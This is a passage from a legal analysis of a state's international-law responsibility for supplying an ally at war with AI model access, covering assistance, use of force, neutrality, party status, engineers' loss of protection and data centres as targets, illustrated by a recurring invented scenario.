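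On Day 40, the lawyer must first check whether the model had any part in the operation that released the malware. If the ally's programmers wrote and launched it without the model, the supplier at most freed their time, which is probably too remote a contribution to count as assistance. If the model wrote the malware, the link is close enough, but the government's knowledge still falls short. It knew from the blackouts that the ally would attack a power grid, but the blackouts gave no indication that self-spreading code would reach an uninvolved state. That state would have a claim against the supplier for assisting the ally only if somebody in the government knew how the malware spread and was practically certain that it would cross the border.

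If the company had transferred the weights on Day 1 and provided no further support, the Day 20 report would not affect the supplying state's responsibility under Article 16, because the aid would have ended 19 days earlier, when nobody in the government had reason to expect either blackout. Common Article 1 would still apply on the broad reading, but the government could only put pressure on the ally, because it would have no service to restrict.

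## Deciding whether the supply is itself a use of force or a breach of neutrality

A supplying state cannot be responsible under Article 16 if every operation its ally carries out is lawful, but the supply itself can still be unlawful. Some military help counts as a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, even if the helper's own troops never fire. The law of neutrality also limits what a state outside a war may give to those fighting it, and a breach does not depend on what the recipient does with the supplies.

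### Arming, training and funding

In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that arming and training the contras "can certainly be said to involve the threat or use of force". It held that merely funding them was not a use of force, but that financing, like arming and training, breached the United States' duty not to intervene in Nicaragua's affairs. In 2005 the Court found that Uganda had violated the ban on force by giving military support to rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

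The Court also held that supplying weapons or logistical support to rebels falls short of an armed attack, so the state they are fighting may not use force against the supplier in self-defence. A supplying state should not rely too heavily on this protection, because the United States holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, and an enemy could take the same view.

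Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force. Under its commentary, which follows the Nicaragua judgment, a state uses force if it gives an organised armed group malware and the training to use it against another state, but not if it merely funds a group of hacktivists. *Cyberspace and the jus ad bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) found that every state that had addressed the threshold looked at the consequences of the operation. Supplying a model that the recipient uses only to copy documents is therefore unlikely to count as force, but supplying one that it uses to wreck power stations may.

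The line between supplying arms and supplying money is hard to draw for AI models. Attempted attacks are now so cheap that a government could equip an ally for many of them by paying a modest bill. Giving the ally cash that it can spend on anything is funding, but buying it credits that work only on an offensive-capable model is in substance supplying the weapon. Embedded engineers strengthen the comparison with the contras, because they adapt the tool and show the ally's officers how to use it.

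### Aid to a state at war

The Nicaragua case and the Tallinn Manual's example both concern support for armed groups, whereas an ally is a state with its own army. Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff argue in *Are States Aiding and Assisting Ukraine and Russia Using Force?* (Articles of War, 2023) that the Court's reasoning also applies to support for states, because limiting it to rebels would defeat the purpose of the ban on the use of force.

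Their test lists factors that governments are likely to weigh, none of them decisive: the supplier's intent to contribute to the ally's use of force, how soon the help takes effect, how directly it leads to the force, what kind of help it is, the geopolitical context and the help's impact. They expect impact to matter most, while uniforms and body armour would count for little. They set the threshold high but conclude that some of the states arming the two sides in Ukraine had probably crossed it. By March 2023, more than 50 states had given Ukraine over $45 billion in security support.

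Several of these factors count against a supplier that gives an ally hosted access to an offensive-capable model. The supplier knows that the ally wants the model for attacks, the model carries out much of the operation, and the effect can follow within hours. Impact varies more, from blinding air defences before a bombing raid, which may decide a battle, to taking a ministry's website offline for an afternoon, which changes almost nothing.

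Green (2023), in *The provision of weapons and logistical support to Ukraine*, doubts that arming another state is a use of force. The UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 treats support for rebels as a possible use of force, but he notes that it has no equivalent for help to a government. He also thinks the Court drew too fine a distinction between weapons and the money to buy them. Orakhelashvili, in *Of apples, oranges and analogies*, objects that Schmitt and Biggerstaff conflate the law on force with the law of state responsibility. The objection has some weight because Article 16 already covers help with another state's unlawful force and requires knowledge. That requirement would no longer protect a supplier if the same help counted as its own use of force.

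State practice has not settled whether supplying weapons is itself a use of force. The question matters most for states that arm an aggressor. If Iran's supply of drones to Russia was a use of force, Iran violated the ban on force and could not plead self-defence. A state that supplies the victim has a good defence either way, because it can plead collective self-defence if the supply counts as force.

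### Collective self-defence

Article 51 of the Charter lets a state use force to defend another state that has suffered an armed attack. In the words of Reiss Center on Law and Security's *What You Need to Know* (2023), it is "well-established" that Ukraine may call on others for this help. The supplying state must be able to show that:

- an armed attack on the ally took place;
- the ally asked for help;
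- the help was necessary to repel the attack and proportionate to that aim.

A state acting in self-defence must report its measures to the Security Council immediately. In the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was accused of arming rebels. The ICJ rejected the plea by twelve votes to three, finding that there had been no armed attack.

In Green's view, Ukraine's supporters would easily meet the conditions. Russia's invasion was an armed attack, Ukraine has repeatedly asked for help, and the help has if anything been less than Ukraine needed. Only the report to the Security Council is missing. Most lawyers think a missing report does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, but the Court said in 1986 that the lack of one may be evidence of whether the state believed it was acting in self-defence.

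On the usual view, self-defence justifies only force, so a state that reports its deliveries under Article 51 comes close to admitting that it is using force. Russell Buchan, a British international lawyer, argues that self-defence can also justify measures short of force, which would remove that implication, but Green finds little state practice to support this.

A government lawyer can argue that the supply was not force and, if it was, that it was collective self-defence. The self-defence argument requires a request from the ally dated before access begins, a written assessment of why the ally needs the model, and a draft report to the Security Council.

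### The neutrality rules

The basic texts of neutrality law date from 1907 and require neutral states to abstain from supplying the belligerents, prevent them from using neutral territory, and treat them impartially. The ICJ confirmed in 1996 that neutrality applies in every international armed conflict, whatever weapons the parties use. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) notes that the United States thinks some of these duties begin only once a conflict reaches a certain duration and intensity.

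| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hague Convention XIII, Article 6 | A neutral state may not supply a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or war material of any kind. |
| Hague Convention V, Article 5 | It must not let belligerents move troops or munitions across its territory, set up military communications there or recruit fighters there. |
| Hague Convention V, Article 7 | It need not prevent the export of arms, or of anything else useful to an army, to either side. |
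| Hague Convention V, Article 8 | It need not stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. |
| Hague Convention V, Article 9 | Any restriction it imposes on such exports or communications must apply to both sides, and it must hold the private owners of communications networks to the same standard. |
| Tallinn Manual, Rules 150 and 151 | Belligerents may not conduct hostile cyber operations against neutral infrastructure or in neutral territory. |
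| Tallinn Manual, Rule 152 | A neutral state may not knowingly allow such operations from infrastructure in its territory or under its exclusive control. |
| Tallinn Manual, Rule 153 | If it fails to stop them, the injured belligerent may take the steps necessary to counter them, including cyber operations. |
| Tallinn Manual, Rule 154 | A state may not rely on neutrality to avoid Security Council enforcement measures. |

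Article 6 appears in a convention on naval war, but *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) applies it to all forms of warfare. Articles 6 and 7 appear to conflict because they treat governments and traders differently. A neutral government could not sell rifles to a belligerent, but a private manufacturer could, because the drafters wanted to preserve ordinary commerce. The text in Harvard Law School's *Hague Convention* covers arms and "anything which could be of use to an army or fleet", which is broad enough to include a model's parameter files.

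The distinction between state supply and private trade worked better when governments took little part in the arms trade. Today a company may need a licence to export a model capable of offensive cyber operations. Tang reads "directly or indirectly" in Article 6 to cover a state that facilitates or merely approves a private sale, but she accepts that licensing alone does not show partiality. Article 7 lets a state leave trade alone, and a licence arguably only removes an obstacle the state had created. This defence is weak if the government negotiated the deal, paid for it or waived a rule to make it possible.

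### A telephone line or war material

A government that wants to remain neutral while a company serves its ally will try to bring the model under Article 8 of Hague Convention V. This argument has a reasonable starting point, because the Tallinn Manual accepts that belligerents may use the public internet for military purposes even when parts of it lie in neutral territory. Article 3 of the Convention supports the same argument. It forbids a belligerent to use a wireless station that it set up in neutral territory before the war for purely military purposes, unless the station was open to public messages.

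An officer who uses a commercial chatbot to translate a document is using something close to a public telephone. A model with offensive capabilities is hardly a public service, because the company opens it only to customers it has vetted. It also finds the weakness, writes the code and may run the attack, whereas a telephone line transmits a person's orders to the people who will carry them out.

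Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt have defended the communications analogy for malware. According to Tang, they argue that an attacker might not control the route malware takes and that a neutral state is unlikely to identify the data as it passes through. Tang replies that malware can affect a war even if both points are true. Biller and Schmitt's argument also concerns a neutral state whose cables the malware only crosses. A company that hosts a model knows who its customer is and can log or stop the work, so their argument does not protect a state that knows what such a company on its territory is doing.

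Another weakness of the war material analogy is that the conventions do not define the term. Tang would ask whether an item has a real effect on the military course of the war, a test that software and even intelligence can meet. Switzerland's War Material Act is narrower, covering only equipment that is specifically designed or modified for combat and that civilians do not generally use. A general-purpose model would fall outside the Swiss definition but might be war material under Tang's test, while a version adapted to enemy air-defence networks would probably be war material under both.

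Tang also relies on the French and British contraband lists of 1939 and 1940, which included documents, maps and communications equipment. But these lists do not show what a neutral government had to withhold. Contraband was goods that a belligerent could seize on their way to its enemy, and private traders in neutral countries could often sell them lawfully.

Neither analogy quite fits hosted access, because the company delivers nothing. The attack runs on machines in the host state, so hosted access is more like letting a belligerent operate from neutral territory. If so, Article 5 and Rule 152 matter more than Article 6, and a government could be worse off with hosted access than with a company's private sale of the weights, which Article 7 may cover. Under Rule 153, the enemy could also claim a right to disable the servers. The Manual's commentary limits that right to serious violations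 that pose an immediate threat when no timely alternative exists. Tang considers that the UN Charter now rules out force as a response to a breach of neutrality, which would leave the enemy with protests, legal claims and countermeasures.

### Access for one side only

Even if a model were like a telephone line, the government would still have to satisfy Article 9. It could leave the service open to both belligerents or close it to both. If it barred foreign access in general and exempted only its ally, it would be restricting only one belligerent. Article 9 would also require it to make the company treat both sides alike.

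A neutral state has more latitude over ordinary trade. Cordey and Kohler write that it need not ensure equal sales to both sides, provided that any ban it imposes covers both. A company that sells to only one belligerent because the other has no money, or because the company has never done business there, does not put its government in breach. But governments now decide who may buy the most capable models, and the more they do so, the harder it is to present the sales as private decisions.

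Tang also quotes the view that commercial differences from before the war may continue, except that a neutral state may not deliver war material. A government could therefore tolerate an ally's existing subscription to an office assistant. She thinks the government would have to review an existing military contract once the ally went to war.

### Strict and qualified neutrality

On the strict view, the duties of neutrality bind every state outside the war, even when one side is plainly the aggressor. Tang defends this view because states disagree about who the victim is, and because powerful governments claim to be rescuing victims when they fuel other people's wars. She cites support for the coalitions in Iraq and Yemen as examples. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court relied on neutrality to question the overflight rights and transport that Germany had given American and British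 forces during the Iraq war.

The American attorney general Robert Jackson made the best-known case against strict neutrality in 1941, arguing that the civilised world need not be impartial between an aggressor and its victims. Under qualified neutrality, which follows that idea, a state may arm the victim of aggression and remain neutral. Coventry, in a University of Reading thesis on intelligence sharing, calls strict neutrality a relic of the nineteenth century. Critics of strict neutrality say that it dates from a period when states could lawfully go to war, and that it makes no sense to ban aggression and also ban outsiders from helping the victim resist it.

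There are two ways to justify qualified neutrality legally. One is to show that state practice has established a new customary rule, though many scholars doubt that such a rule exists. The other is to interpret the old duties of neutrality in light of the right of self-defence, so that they do not prohibit helping a state under armed attack. The second is more persuasive because it does not depend on how many governments have endorsed qualified neutrality, and because it limits the exemption, which lasts only while the recipient's own defence is necessary and proportionate.

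In a clear case, the two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Tang accepts that a state can probably give proportionate help to the victim of a peremptory norm violation, and would justify that help as a collective countermeasure. However, lawyers still dispute whether states other than the victim may take countermeasures. Countermeasures should also be reversible, and delivering a weapon is not. Hosted access to a model fits that requirement somewhat better because the supplier can end it, although nobody can undo the attacks already made with it.

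### What states said about arming Ukraine

The states that sent weapons after February 2022 mostly described the deliveries as support for Ukraine's own right of self-defence. NATO and President Joe Biden used that language, and Ireland and Mexico said much the same in the Security Council in September 2022. The German government was the most explicit, telling parliament in May 2022 that the deliveries did not cross the threshold of collective self-defence.

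A few statements may have invoked collective self-defence. Norway told the Security Council that other states were entitled to respond to Ukraine's call for help, and Albania said Article 51 provided a legal basis for any assistance. Green thinks both statements can be read as invoking collective self-defence or not. The European Parliament mentioned it expressly in June 2022, but the Parliament does not run the EU's foreign policy and may only have been repeating the wording of Article 51. Russian officials said Russia was at war with NATO, but Green found no occasion on which Russia expressly accused the suppliers of breaching Article 2(4).

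Most states that supplied Ukraine gave no legal explanation of their position on neutrality. Germany's justice minister was an exception, telling parliament that the UN Charter had to some extent overridden the old duty of neutrality. Russia replied that the suppliers were breaching neutrality and that the General Assembly had no authority to declare it the aggressor. Austria, Ireland and Malta opposed the invasion but abstained, citing their neutrality, when the EU decided to pay for lethal weapons. Tang treats this as evidence that funding alone can breach neutrality, but the abstentions may equally reflect the three countries' own neutrality policies, which can be stricter than the general law.

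The suppliers' silence is more consistent with qualified neutrality than with a belief that they were breaking the law for good reasons. This is weak evidence, though, because governments also avoid legal arguments that might make them sound like participants in a war.

### Common mistakes

A neutral government that supplies war material breaches Article 6 even if it knows of no wrongful act and none occurs. The knowledge requirement of Article 16 does not apply to neutrality, though lawyers often apply it there.

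Article 7 excuses a state for not stopping private trade in arms, but it does not give the government a right to supply arms itself, though some read it that way.

A state can condemn the aggressor without breaching neutrality, provided it observes every Hague rule. If its defence ministry pays for the ally's account with an AI provider, declaring itself neutral does not cure the breach.

### The invented example with the ally as victim

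The enemy invaded, so an armed attack took place. If the ally asked for the model, the supplying state can plead collective self-defence for the access it licensed. Whether that access was a use of force remains open. The engineers' work, the speed of the operations and the Day 10 attack on the air defences' logistics support the enemy's case. Green's doubts and the suppliers' practice since 2022 support the supplying state's. On either view, the supplying state's help was lawful under Article 2(4), provided it was necessary and proportionate.

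The deliberate blackout on Day 33 complicates the government's claim of collective self-defence. The ally keeps its right to defend itself after one unlawful attack, and helping its lawful operations can still be collective self-defence, but helping with the blackout cannot. If the government kept access open for the remaining 12 days without new limits, the enemy would argue that the help no longer served only defence. If that argument succeeded, the government could also lose its exemption under qualified neutrality.

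On the strict view of neutrality, the supplying state was in breach from Day 1 because it licensed a service for one belligerent and the service ran from its territory. For the engineers, it might try to rely on Article 6 of Hague Convention V, under which a neutral state is not responsible for people who cross the border separately to offer their services. But four employees whom a company sends together under a government licence do not fit that description well. The state would then have to rely on a collective countermeasure. This is a weaker position than qualified neutrality, but even Tang would probably accept it against a clear invasion.

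### If neither side is clearly the aggressor

Suppose instead that the war began with an exchange of fire across a disputed border. Each government says the other fired first. The Security Council has taken no position, and the General Assembly is divided. The supplying state believes its ally.

A plea of collective self-defence requires that the ally suffered an armed attack, which the supplying state may be unable to prove. A court would decide for itself whether the attack occurred, and the plea would fail even if the state had made an honest mistake. If the court found no armed attack and treated the supply of model access as a use of force, the supplying state would have violated Article 2(4). Qualified neutrality has the same weakness, because it protects a state only when it helps a victim of aggression.

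The cautious course is to apply the strict rules. The government should suspend the licence for both armies, withdraw the engineers and make the company refuse military work for either side on the same terms. It could still send humanitarian aid and let the company sell ordinary civilian services to both countries. Help that only protects the ally's networks is less risky than help with attacks, but under Tang's test it can still be war material if it affects the fighting.

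If the ally had hosted access to the model before the war, the neutral state could not simply let the contract run, because continuing the service would be wartime supply. If the parties had completed the transfer of the model's weights in peacetime, the neutral state would not need to recover them, but it should not send updates.

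## Deciding whether the supplying state has become a party to the war

Governments that arm a country at war usually say that they are not joining the war. In law, a state joins a war by becoming a party to the conflict, and the law of armed conflict then governs its relations with the enemy. Whether a state has become a party depends on its part in the fighting. A finding that it assisted a wrongful act, used force or breached neutrality does not settle the question.

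A state can become a party to a war lawfully, for example by fighting alongside an invaded state at its request, and it can break international law without becoming a party. During the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, Kuwait reportedly opened its airspace to Iraqi combat aircraft and gave Iraq money and logistical help. This breached neutrality, but only Iran treated Kuwait as a party. In *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, a Chatham House paper, Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024) apply the same reasoning to a state that assists a wrongful act or approves an illegal arms transfer. They think that even help that counts as a use of force does not automatically make the helper a party, because they found no sign that governments make that connection.

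### What changes when a state becomes a party

Once a state is a party to the war, the enemy may target its soldiers under the law of armed conflict, and those captured are entitled to prisoner-of-war protections. The state must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in its own operations, and the law of armed conflict generally applies throughout its territory.

Party status does not give the enemy a right to attack. Each use of force still needs a justification under the UN Charter, and an aggressor has none against a state that is lawfully defending its victim. Wentker (2023), in *At war?*, argues that the Charter's ban applies to each act of force, in peace or war, and so rejects some scholars' view that only the law of armed conflict governs force between states that are already fighting. Party status still matters in practice because aggressors rarely admit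 to being aggressors and their commanders choose targets by the law of armed conflict.

### Wentker's test and the Red Cross's test

No treaty explains how a state joins a war that has already begun, and governments hardly ever declare war now. Lawyers have therefore derived tests from the structure of the law and from what states have said in past wars.

Alexander Wentker, a German international lawyer, proposes two conditions for a state to become a party to a war. The state's act must have a direct connection to hostilities, meaning that it harms the enemy in one step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. The state must also coordinate with another party on the same side. In 2023 Wentker required enough coordination to give the state a role in deciding how the operations are conducted. The 2024 Chatham House paper requires only some degree of cooperation or coordination,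 so a supplier with little say over its ally's operations can more easily become a party under that version.

The state must know the relevant facts, including how its ally uses the help, but it does not have to want to be a party. A supplier deceived by its ally therefore does not meet the test. The state also does not have to use force itself. In 2003 the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as fellow belligerents against Iraq because they let American forces launch attacks from their territory. It did not take that view of Ireland, Italy or Germany, which had allowed only stopovers. Kuwait denied the facts but did not dispute the legal reasoning.

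Under Wentker's test, supplying money, weapons or general training is not enough to make a state a party to the war, because these cause harm only when the ally uses them. Helping to plan a particular attack can be enough, as can refuelling combat aircraft during one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) developed its support-based approach for civil wars in which foreign forces help one side. It has four conditions:

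- an armed conflict is already under way;
- the supporting state takes actions related to the conduct of hostilities in that conflict;
- those actions support one of the parties;
- the state has officially decided to give that support.

The ICRC distinguishes help that directly affects the opponent's ability to carry out military operations from help that builds up the recipient's forces. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), Michael Schmitt extends this approach to wars between states, which ICRC lawyers had suggested was possible. He would consider whether the supporter intends to contribute to specific operations, how much the help benefits those operations, how integral it is to them, and how soon the ally uses it.

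The main difference for a supplier of AI models is that the ICRC does not require the supplier to have a role in the ally's decisions. A ministry that signs a licence has already made an official decision, so under the ICRC's approach the dispute would be about how directly the model's work affects the enemy.

### Objections to the tests

State practice does not clearly establish either test. In *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, a 2025 reply to reviewers of his book, Wentker accepts that his line between direct and indirect help is approximate and says that general theories of causation did little to sharpen it. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Party Status to Armed Conflict*, Paul Berman, a government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, finds the criteria close to what states do but doubts that governments would endorse every part of the analysis. He also points out that the criteria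 could easily make a state a party to a war, since its own forces need not fire a shot.

Another difficulty with the ICRC's approach is that it was developed for civil wars. Critics worry that counting several supporters' contributions together in those wars makes it easier to apply the permissive targeting rules of armed conflict instead of human rights law. Schmitt thinks that support that makes a state a party to a civil war should also make it a party to a war between states.

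Another objection is that intelligence support does not make a state a party to a war. Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, took this view in 2008 and wrote that support must be closely related in space and time to measures that harm the enemy. Schmitt accepts this test but thinks some intelligence meets it. His view is more persuasive, because coordinates that an artillery crew uses within minutes are closer to the harm than the shell that another country delivered a month earlier.

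In *Legal arguments and political cost*, a critique of the Chatham House paper, Orakhelashvili notes that the paper concentrates on humanitarian law and gives priority to the notion of a party to the conflict. A government that has shown it is not a party must still comply with the rules on assistance, the use of force and neutrality, so the test does not settle whether its help was lawful.

### Weapons and intelligence for Ukraine

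NATO governments have consistently said that supplying weapons does not make them parties to the war in Ukraine, and both tests support them. But according to a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said in December 2022 that the United States and NATO were participating directly, and not only by providing weapons. Russia's deputy UN ambassador argued that Poland would be involved if Ukrainian jets took off from Polish bases to fight and returned there for maintenance. This argument resembles the American position on Kuwait and Qatar in 2003, and supporters of Ukraine should take it seriously.

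Intelligence sharing is the hardest part of the record to judge. In spring 2022, news outlets reported that American intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals and sink the cruiser Moskva. The Pentagon denied providing the locations of senior commanders or taking part in Ukraine's targeting decisions. Officials said they had identified the Moskva when Ukraine asked about a ship, without knowing that an attack would follow. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that Washington had a rule against giving targeting information on particular generals, and that lawyers thought this could help show that the United States was not a party to the war.

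Russian officials answered that Washington was "essentially coordinating and developing military operations". Wentker thinks there is a good case that the United States had become a party to the war, if the reports were accurate. Schmitt reaches the same conclusion more tentatively. American officials disputed the facts, which suggests that Washington also believed detailed targeting help could make it a party.

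According to The Star's *Kremlin says US already gives Ukraine intelligence on a regular basis* (2025), reports in October 2025 said that Washington would give Ukraine intelligence on energy infrastructure deep inside Russia for long-range strikes. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that the United States already passed intelligence to Ukraine regularly, presenting the new help as a continuation of existing support.

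The United States has also used this help as leverage. In March 2025 it suspended intelligence sharing for about a week while pressing Ukraine to negotiate. If it had been a party before the suspension, such a short break would probably not have ended that status, because Wentker would presume that a party remains one until its contribution clearly changes. In November 2025 Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's allies considering actions in case US stops sharing intelligence with Kyiv* (2025) described reports that the United States had threatened to stop sharing again unless Ukraine accepted a peace plan. A supplier that can cut off help has leverage over its ally, but it takes part in the ally's operations only if it uses that leverage to influence particular attacks.

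### Cyber support and Starlink

In June 2022 General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said his forces had conducted operations "across the full spectrum" to support Ukraine, including offensive ones. The White House said this did not conflict with its policy of avoiding direct military confrontation with Russia. Wentker concludes that such operations could make a state a party to the war, but Nakasone gave too little detail to decide whether these did. *With a little help from my friends?* (Müller and Harnisch, 2023) reports that, by February 2023, Russia had not described the operations as a use of armed force.

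Müller and Harnisch considered intelligence sharing much more likely than offensive cyber operations to draw a supporter into a war, because combining cyber operations with conventional attacks was very expensive. That reason is much weaker in late 2026, because AI models have made break-ins far cheaper. An ally can now afford to use cyber operations to support many of its strikes, so a supporter that runs those operations will contribute to specific attacks more often.

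Other American help was defensive. The Cyber National Mission Force, part of Cyber Command, sent 43 specialists to Ukraine. Its commander describes them in Interfax-Ukraine's *US Cyber National Mission Force dispatches 43 specialists to Ukraine* as defence teams that hunt for adversaries and their tools. Müller and Harnisch argue that purely defensive cyber help cannot make a state a party, because it denies the attacker a gain without harming it. They found that Russia had said nothing about the legality of Western cyber support in the war's first year.

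Schmitt and Wentker are less categorical. Both think that intelligence helping an ally escape or disrupt a specific strike can make the supplying state a party to the war. Removing malware from a ministry's computers falls well short of this, but disabling the network of a missile battery that is preparing to fire probably does not. A cyber operation's connection to a particular military operation therefore matters more than whether it is defensive.

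The Tallinn Mechanism, which Western governments set up in December 2023 to coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine, carries little risk of making its members parties to the war under either test. Its members keep it separate from military aid, and better protection for civilian networks is a general capability.

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, is a harder case because Ukrainian forces depend on it. SpaceX said in 2023 that it had limited Ukraine's use of the service to control drones, a use it had never intended. Those decisions were the company's, so they did not make the United States a party to the war. American government payments for the service did not either, because funding a communications network is general support. Russian officials threatened to treat commercial satellites as legitimate targets if they served military purposes, but that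 threat concerns the satellites and does not depend on the United States being a party.

In November 2026 General Rob Magowan, head of Britain's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, said that Britain was conducting offensive cyber operations against Russia. Militarnyi's *UK Conducts Offensive Cyber Operations Against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea* (2026) reports that he justified them by the threat to Britain but disclosed no Russian targets. The report includes no Russian reply. If Britain acts alone, it does not become Ukraine's co-party, because it is not coordinating with Ukraine. Its operations could at most start a separate armed conflict with Russia, and only if they amounted to a resort to armed force. If Britain plans them with Ukraine, it could become a party to the existing war even if the operations fall below that threshold.

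### The four ways of supply in order of risk

In his 2025 reply, Wentker discussed AI systems that help commanders choose targets. He would ask who deploys and operates the system. If the supplying state keeps operating it during specific operations and passes on the results, the help resembles sharing target intelligence. If the ally operates the system, the supplier has provided a military tool like any other, and its connection to hostilities is indirect.

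The same reasoning applies to a model that breaks into networks, except that whoever operates the model may harm the enemy directly. This reasoning gives the following order, from the highest risk of party status to the lowest.

| Form of supply | Why it ranks here | What would change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operation at the ally's request | The supplying state's own personnel harm the enemy in pursuit of an objective that the ally named | Lower if they only collect general intelligence |
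| Embedded engineers | They work beside the people who plan attacks, so their help can become part of a specific operation | Much higher if their own government instructs them; low if they are company staff who follow only the ally's orders |
| Hosted access | The ally operates the model, but the model runs on the host state's territory throughout the attack | Higher if the government approves targets or has the model adjusted for an operation |
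| Weights transfer | The ally operates the model on its own machines, as it would any weapon it had received | Higher if the supplier helps to adapt the model to a particular target |

When an ally uses a model hosted in another state, one could argue that the host state has let the ally launch attacks from its territory, as Kuwait and Qatar did for the United States. The comparison is imperfect because those governments let another army attack from their soil, whereas a cloud customer sends commands from abroad and its own officers choose the targets. Wentker and colleagues would also not treat a host state as a party if it had no involvement in the operations. But a government that licensed the service for wartime use cannot claim to be wholly uninvolved, and knowing about particular attacks in advance would weaken its position further.

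Reviewing each target would help the supplying state avoid assisting unlawful attacks, but it would also give that state a role in deciding how its ally fights. A general rule, such as a ban on attacking power grids, carries less risk of making the supplier a party to the war because it restricts the tool without involving the supplier in any particular operation.

Officials may not notice coordination they are responsible for when automated systems carry it out. Suppose the supplying state's AI agent finds a weakness in an enemy network and passes it directly to the ally's agent, which exploits it minutes later. Wentker would still count exchanges between the two states' systems as coordination. He accepts that automated systems may leave governments less aware of their partners' decisions, and that the law may have to give more weight to the decision to deploy such systems. A government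 that connects its agents to its ally's should therefore assume it will be responsible for knowing what they exchange.

### When an engineer directly participates in hostilities

Civilian engineers can lose their protection from attack by directly participating in hostilities, even if their home state never becomes a party to the war. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, causes that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against the other.

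An engineer who writes an exploit for that night's target probably meets all three conditions. One who restarts a crashed server or teaches officers to use the interface probably does not, because the link to any harm is indirect. Adapting the model to a type of enemy radar is harder to classify, and the classification may depend on whether a particular attack is planned. The same conditions apply to the company engineers at the US National Security Agency when they work on operations that are part of an armed conflict.

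Civilians lose protection only "for such time" as they participate in hostilities. Under the broader of two views at a workshop described by the Lieber Institute, that period includes all the time an engineer is available to change the system. An engineer with a one-year contract could therefore be a lawful target for the entire year, including while asleep in a hotel.

The narrower view, which counts only the time spent making changes, fits the treaty's wording better, but it protects engineers less than it may seem. Most of the workshop's participants agreed that a developer who no longer controls or oversees a tool has stopped participating, like someone who has planted a roadside bomb and left. They made an exception for a person known or reasonably expected to participate again. An engineer who adapts the model before every attack could fall under that exception, in which case the two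 views lead to almost the same result.

An engineer who takes part remotely may also lose protection. Most participants thought this could happen even to someone in a country outside the war. They added that a state would be unlikely to attack such a person, partly because a strike would violate that country's sovereignty.

An engineer's participation alone does not make the engineer's home state a party to the war, because an engineer who follows the ally's orders is not acting for the home state. The engineer may still be prosecuted if captured, because civilians who fight do not have a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war.

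### When a data centre is a military objective

A data centre is normally a civilian object, but one where a model is directing attacks on enemy networks would qualify as a military objective because of its use.

According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, Ukrainian drones struck Russia's largest data centre, which belongs to Sberbank, on 14 October 2026, after Ukraine had attacked data centres of the technology company Yandex three times within a week. The Yandex sites housed all three of its working supercomputers. Sberbank said that its services continued normally, while Yandex's taxi and food delivery businesses reported disruption.

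Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites. This does not justify the strikes, because Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each site contributed to Russian military action, and the reports described no military use. Damaging Russia's AI industry might weaken its economy, but most states do not accept that an object is a military objective just because it helps pay for a war. The United States, however, takes a broader view of objects that sustain the enemy's war effort.

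The test for military objectives also covers intended future use, which could matter for the Sberbank site, where Russia's biggest supercomputer is due to start work in 2027. Ukraine would need evidence that Russia planned to use the supercomputer for military work. Attack planners would also have to consider the nearby nuclear power plant, although no damage was reported there or at a nearby hydroelectric plant.

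If the sites were military objectives, harm to civilians would still count in the proportionality assessment. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the facilities hit made up about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. Yandex restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. States that treat data as an object would count foreseeable losses of this kind as civilian damage.

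If the supplying state is not a party to the war, its data centres have additional protection because the law of armed conflict generally covers only the parties' territory. A missile strike on one would be a use of force against an outside state and would start a new armed conflict between the two countries. If the supplying state is a party, the enemy could treat the servers that run the model as a military objective. The enemy would still have to find the right building, which is difficult when a cloud company can move the work elsewhere, and consider the civilian customers who share the building. Disabling the ally's account or a few servers through a cyber operation might achieve the same advantage with much less harm.

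### Common mistakes

Whether a state is a party to the war depends on the facts, although politicians often treat the enemy's accusation or their own denial as deciding it. An accusation still matters politically, because the enemy may act on its own reading of the law. Wentker and colleagues advise governments to consider publishing the reasons for their position.

The size or sophistication of a weapons delivery does not determine whether the supplier becomes a party to the war. Supplying fighter jets does not make a state a party, but providing a single set of target coordinates might.

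Calling a conflict a proxy war also does little to settle whether the supporting state is a party to it. If that state controlled its ally so completely that the ally's acts were legally its own, the supporting state would be the only party on that side. If it had less control, the ordinary tests would apply.

### The invented example

The supplying state is probably not a party on Day 10. The ally's cyber command chose the air defence logistics system as the target and ran the attack, and nothing suggests that the supplying state's government knew about it beforehand. Under Wentker's test, the government provided a tool and had no role in the operation. The enemy would have a better argument under the ICRC's approach, that the government officially approved a service that directly disabled part of the enemy's air defences. The government would answer that it approved general access, which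 built up the ally's capabilities, and that the ally alone used this access to carry out an attack.

The Day 20 report does not change this. The government learned from it about a past operation, which may matter for assistance and for the duty to ensure respect for the law, but it had no part in planning the next one. Leaving access open until Day 33 was therefore not enough to make the state a party to the war, even if doing so was unlawful on other grounds.

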